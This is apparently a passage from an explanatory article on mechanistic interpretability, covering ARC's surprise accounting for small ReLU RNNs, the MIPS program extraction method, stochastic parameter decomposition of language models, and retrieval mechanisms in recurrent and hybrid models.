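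ARC's other standard, *surprise accounting*, is stricter and measures explanations in bits. A yes-or-no check that was equally likely to go either way adds one bit, and a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds ten. The total includes the bits from every check in the explanation, plus any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains given the explanation. ARC calls a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network.

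### Ten parameters

AlgZoo has four families of networks. ARC has spent the most time on plain ReLU RNNs without bias terms that read a list of numbers and must give the position of the second-largest. After the last number, the output layer gives one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. The test inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution.

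The smallest of these networks has two hidden units and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It makes an error about once in 13,000 cases. ARC also built a version by hand that never makes an error, with the weights

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad V = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

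After the network receives the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, its two units hold $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The scores are $x_2 - x_1$ for the first position and $x_1 - x_2$ for the second. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

Once ARC had rescaled the units, which doesn't change a ReLU network's outputs, all the trained weights had the same signs as in the hand-built version, but not the same sizes. ARC then divided the plane of possible inputs into six regions. In each one, the second score minus the first is

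$$a_1x_1 - a_2x_2,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are positive numbers that depend on the region. In four regions, comparing $a_1$ with $a_2$ is enough to show that the answer is always right. The other two regions contain the line $x_1 = x_2$, so there the network is only right everywhere if $a_1$ and $a_2$ are equal. In the trained network they match to about 1 part in 2,048.

This near-match gives the error rate. In each of the two regions, the network's dividing line is off by about 1/4,096 of a radian, for a total of about 1/2,048. All directions in the plane are equally likely, so dividing this total by $2\pi$ gives the share of wrong answers, about 1 in 13,000. This estimate takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

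The explanation uses about 40 bits and leaves almost nothing surprising about the network's accuracy. ARC checked the signs of ten weights and whether each of the four recurrent weights was larger than 1 in size, which took 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in four regions took another 4 bits. Each of the two near-matches accounts for 11 bits, because a match to 1 part in 2,048 has about a 1 in 2,048 probability of occurring by chance.

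ARC considers this a full understanding because training probably had to tune the coefficients until they matched. That seems reasonable, but nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation the training used. If each of the ten weights is a 32-bit number, the upper limit is 320 bits.

### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four hidden units, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC analyzed it using approximate symmetries in the weights. If exchanging some units leaves the weights almost unchanged, the regions come in matching groups, and one calculation can cover a whole group. ARC could have gone through the network region by region again, but it would not count such a list as an adequate explanation, because the number of checks grows too quickly.

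ARC derived two estimates this way, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. They roughly match the efficiency of sampling. It is less clear whether they amount to a full understanding, and ARC says only that it "more-or-less" has one. The analysis also led to a hand-built network that does the same task with 99.99% accuracy.

### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

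The largest of the three networks has 16 hidden units and reads ten numbers. Its accuracy is 95.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. Examining every region is infeasible, since 16 units over ten steps allow up to $2^{160}$ on/off patterns. The weights take up 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, so even a list with one bit per region would be longer than the weights once it covered more than 13,824 regions.

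ARC looked instead for groups of units that depend little on the rest of the network, and found five such units. After rescaling, units 2 and 4 approximately follow

$$u_2 \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(u_2 + u_4), \qquad u_4 \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(x - u_2 - u_4).$$

The sum $u_2 + u_4$ is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. When a new number arrives, $u_2$ stores the old maximum and $u_4$ stores the amount by which the new number exceeds it. The recurrent weights between these units are the same as in the two-unit parity network from the first section. The only difference is one input weight, which is 0 instead of the −1 used in the parity network.

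Three more units use this running maximum:

$$u_6 \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(u_2 - x), \qquad u_7 \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(u_2 + u_4 - x),$$

$$u_1 \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(u_2 + u_4 + u_6 - u_7 - x).$$

The table follows all five units through the inputs 3, 1, 5, 2, 0, with the weights rounded to the values in these formulas.

| Input | $u_2$ | $u_4$ | $u_6$ | $u_7$ | $u_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
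| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

After the input 2, adding 2 to $u_7$ gives 5, the maximum so far. Adding 2 to $u_6$ gives 3, the maximum if we leave out the previous input, 5. At the next step the input is 0, and $u_1$ holds the maximum without the 5, minus that input. These leave-one-out maxima are useful for the task because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest and the new maximum is the second-largest.

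ARC derived these precise candidates from the weights rather than from correlations, but they cover only five of the 16 units. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, so ARC could not isolate them in the same way. The formulas are also approximate, and their errors matter more in units that build on other units. ARC has not worked out how these errors affect the final answer, so it has no good mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy and doesn't claim to have explained the network.

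### A network that works is not an explanation

ARC extended the idea of leave-one-out maxima by building a network by hand that computes all ten of them and reaches 99% accuracy. This shows that the algorithm works, but not that the trained network uses it. The hand-built network needs 22 hidden units, while the trained one has 16. The five units that ARC understands provide only three of the ten maxima, those that leave out one of the last three inputs. ARC has not matched most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network.

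The two networks also behave differently, since the hand-built one must be right and the trained one wrong on at least 3.7% of all inputs. If we used the hand-built network's 99% accuracy to estimate the trained network's, we would be off by 3.7 percentage points, which is about the typical error from testing the trained network on 33 random inputs. An explanation of the trained network has to account for its mistakes as well as its successes.

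### Attempts by readers

Two readers of ARC's post published partial analyses of the 432-parameter network in the comments. The first reader studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8, and found that their contributions to the next step are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variance, but only about 95% in some subsets of the data. The reader called it far from a complete explanation, because it left out most of the other units and only partly explained how the network's weights produce the pattern.

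The other reader, Martin Keane, found that removing almost any unit does serious damage, so the 11 unexplained units can't be ignored. He also set every input to zero except the two largest, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. In this setting, the order in which the ReLUs switch on and off is quite stable, so for each pair of positions one can multiply the active parts of the weight matrices together and study the result as a linear network. Three directions explain 94–98% of the variance in the scores when the largest number comes first, and a single direction explains 87–93% when it comes second.

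An earlier comment in the same thread describes the final hidden state as lying on a spiral whose angle encodes a position. A smaller offset indicates whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. A commenter asked in reply whether this argument could become a mechanistic estimate, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane answered with the analysis of the ReLU patterns, but was not sure it was quite what the commenter had asked for.

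Setting the other eight inputs to zero makes the network easier to study but removes all of its errors, so the 4.7% of mistakes must come from the inputs this analysis leaves out. An accuracy estimate of 100% would be off by 4.7 points, about as much as an estimate from 20 random runs typically is.

ARC has set an open challenge to produce estimates for the 432-parameter network that are as accurate as random sampling's at any given amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests creating many variants of the network by adding noise to its weights, then averaging the squared error over them. Jacob Hilton's talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (31 August 2026) still presented such networks as uninterpreted and described the target as surprisingly difficult. No solution appears to have been published since.

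ARC is now working mainly on networks with random weights, and hopes to extend its methods step by step through training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that a method that uses no samples clearly beats sampling for wide feedforward networks before training. But according to ARC, these methods break down as networks get deeper, and it has opened a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. The contest starts with random networks of eight hidden layers. A recurrent network that reads ten numbers is like a ten-layer network whose layers share the same weights, so the methods would have to handle both the depth and the repeated weights.

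### Turning a network into a program

For some tasks with discrete answers, the whole explanation can be automated. Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, trained small RNNs on 62 algorithmic tasks, such as binary addition, and tried to convert each network into a short Python program. Their method, MIPS, first simplifies the weights and looks for a way to describe the hidden states as whole numbers. For instance, if a unit only takes values near 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6, we can relabel them 0, 1 and 2. This turns the network into a finite automaton, and MIPS then searches for Boolean or arithmetic formulas that reproduce its transition table. For parity, the result could be a single line that adds the input to the state and takes the remainder after division by 2.

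MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not. GPT-4, which had to write the programs without a trained network, solved 30.

A program like this is more useful to a reader than a table of 118 states because it gives the rule in a few lines, but it needs the same checks as any extracted automaton. The method depends on hidden states that form a regular grid. The hidden states of ARC's 432-parameter network vary continuously with its inputs, so there is no small set of values to relabel.

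### Splitting the weights into parts

ARC and Michaud's team start from networks that do one task. Explaining a network that has learned thousands of patterns requires a method that first separates them. *Parameter decomposition* tries to do this by writing the weights as a sum of components that each do one job. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed three requirements: the components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any given input, and each should be as simple as possible.

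Their first method stored a full copy of the network's weights for every component, which was expensive, and they tested it only on three toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these copies with much smaller pieces. They write each weight matrix $M$ as

$$M \approx \sum_c p_c\,q_c^\top,$$

where each piece, or subcomponent, reads one direction $q_c$ of its input and writes to one direction $p_c$ of its output. An auxiliary network predicts how much each subcomponent matters on a particular input, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, and trains the subcomponents so that the output stays the same. A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ stays intact, while one with $g_c = 0$ can shrink by any amount. A further penalty pushes the values of $g_c$ towards zero.

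Because the amounts are random, the unneeded subcomponents must be removable in any combination. This prevents parts from counting as unneeded only because they cancel each other out. For example, a weight of 2 could be split into 2, 5 and −5. Removing 5 and −5 together changes nothing, but removing only 5 gives −3, and removing only −5 gives 7. All three parts therefore count as needed, and the penalty favours the single part 2 instead.

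The method found the known mechanisms in all the toy models from the earlier work and in two harder ones.

### How much of a language model do the parts explain?

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed a four-layer transformer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert words to vectors and back. In addition to using random removals, they searched for the combinations of removals that did the most damage and trained the decomposition to withstand them. The result has about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each position in a text.

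Many of the subcomponents respond to recognisable kinds of text, but together they don't reproduce the model exactly. The table shows the prediction loss with different parts in place, where lower is better. The last column gives the share of its training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Parts in place | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
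| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones intact, others reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with any importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the parts that the method identifies as necessary, the model predicts text about as well as it did 8–12% of the way through training. This description therefore misses some of what the model learned after that point to improve its predictions.

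The adversarial test, which searched for harmful removals among the supposedly unneeded parts, was harder still. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities agree and grows as they differ. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160 steps. They argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but the result shows that some combinations of "unneeded" parts affect the output a great deal.

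Decomposing the same model twice can also give different parts. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, report that when two decompositions of this model start from different random seeds, their best-matching directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. This corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, compared with 0 degrees for perfect agreement. So even when the method works directly on the weights, researchers still have to choose between rival explanations.

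Vigouroux and Sharkey explain the network only on selected inputs. Their method splits up the weights that matter for those inputs and leaves the rest undivided. For code in CSS, a language for styling web pages, it found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS but failed on other languages.

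A larger transformer, with 12 layers, completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Researchers chose two pairs of subcomponents and exchanged their output directions. The edited models then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and their predictions on other text hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than good reconstruction, because the decomposition was not trained to make such exchanges work. The example is relatively easy, though, since it involves two short memorised phrases.

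Vigouroux and Sharkey have not solved the problem of redundancy. If two mechanisms do the same job, a method that keeps as few parts as possible may find only one. This would matter for networks like Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM, where several units briefly stored whether the subject was singular or plural.

### Would it work on a recurrent network?

None of these four papers decomposes a recurrent network. Bushnaq and colleagues say that parameter decomposition can readily be applied to any architecture, and a small example suggests what it would find. The recurrent matrix of the two-unit parity network is already a single subcomponent:

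$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The subcomponent reads $r + s$, the direction that passed all nine interchange tests earlier. The network needs it only when the number of 1s so far is odd. When the number is even, $r + s$ is zero, and we can remove the subcomponent for that step without changing anything.

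But units 2 and 4 in ARC's network have approximately the same recurrent matrix, and they use it to maintain a running maximum. The subcomponent shows what the network reads from the old state and where it writes the result. To tell whether the network computes parity or a maximum, we also need the input weights and the effect of the ReLUs over many steps. A decomposition would also have to account for effects that appear only at later steps. ARC's 432-parameter network would be a good test because five of its units already have a proposed explanation.

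### Large recurrent and hybrid language models

For language models with billions of parameters, researchers have explained particular abilities rather than whole networks. Much of this work concerns retrieval, the ability to find something earlier in the text and use it. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) reports the same two-part mechanism in transformers and in state-space models such as Mamba. One group of heads (parallel parts of a layer) collects the relevant information from a stretch of text, and another group brings it to the position where the model needs it.

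A few heads perform most of this retrieval. In a pruned version of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, disabling a single head lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 66% to 25%, which is no better than guessing. State-space models implement the mechanism less sharply because their weights over earlier positions change more smoothly. In hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with attention, the attention layers tend to perform the second step. When Bick and colleagues replaced one of these heads in a purely recurrent model with an attention-based version, retrieval improved significantly.

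Interventions like these show that the model uses these heads for retrieval, but not how the recurrent state encodes what it stores. Sometimes the important step happens outside the recurrence. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recall which value went with which key. Mamba succeeded because of its short convolution, a separate component that mixes each token with the few before it.
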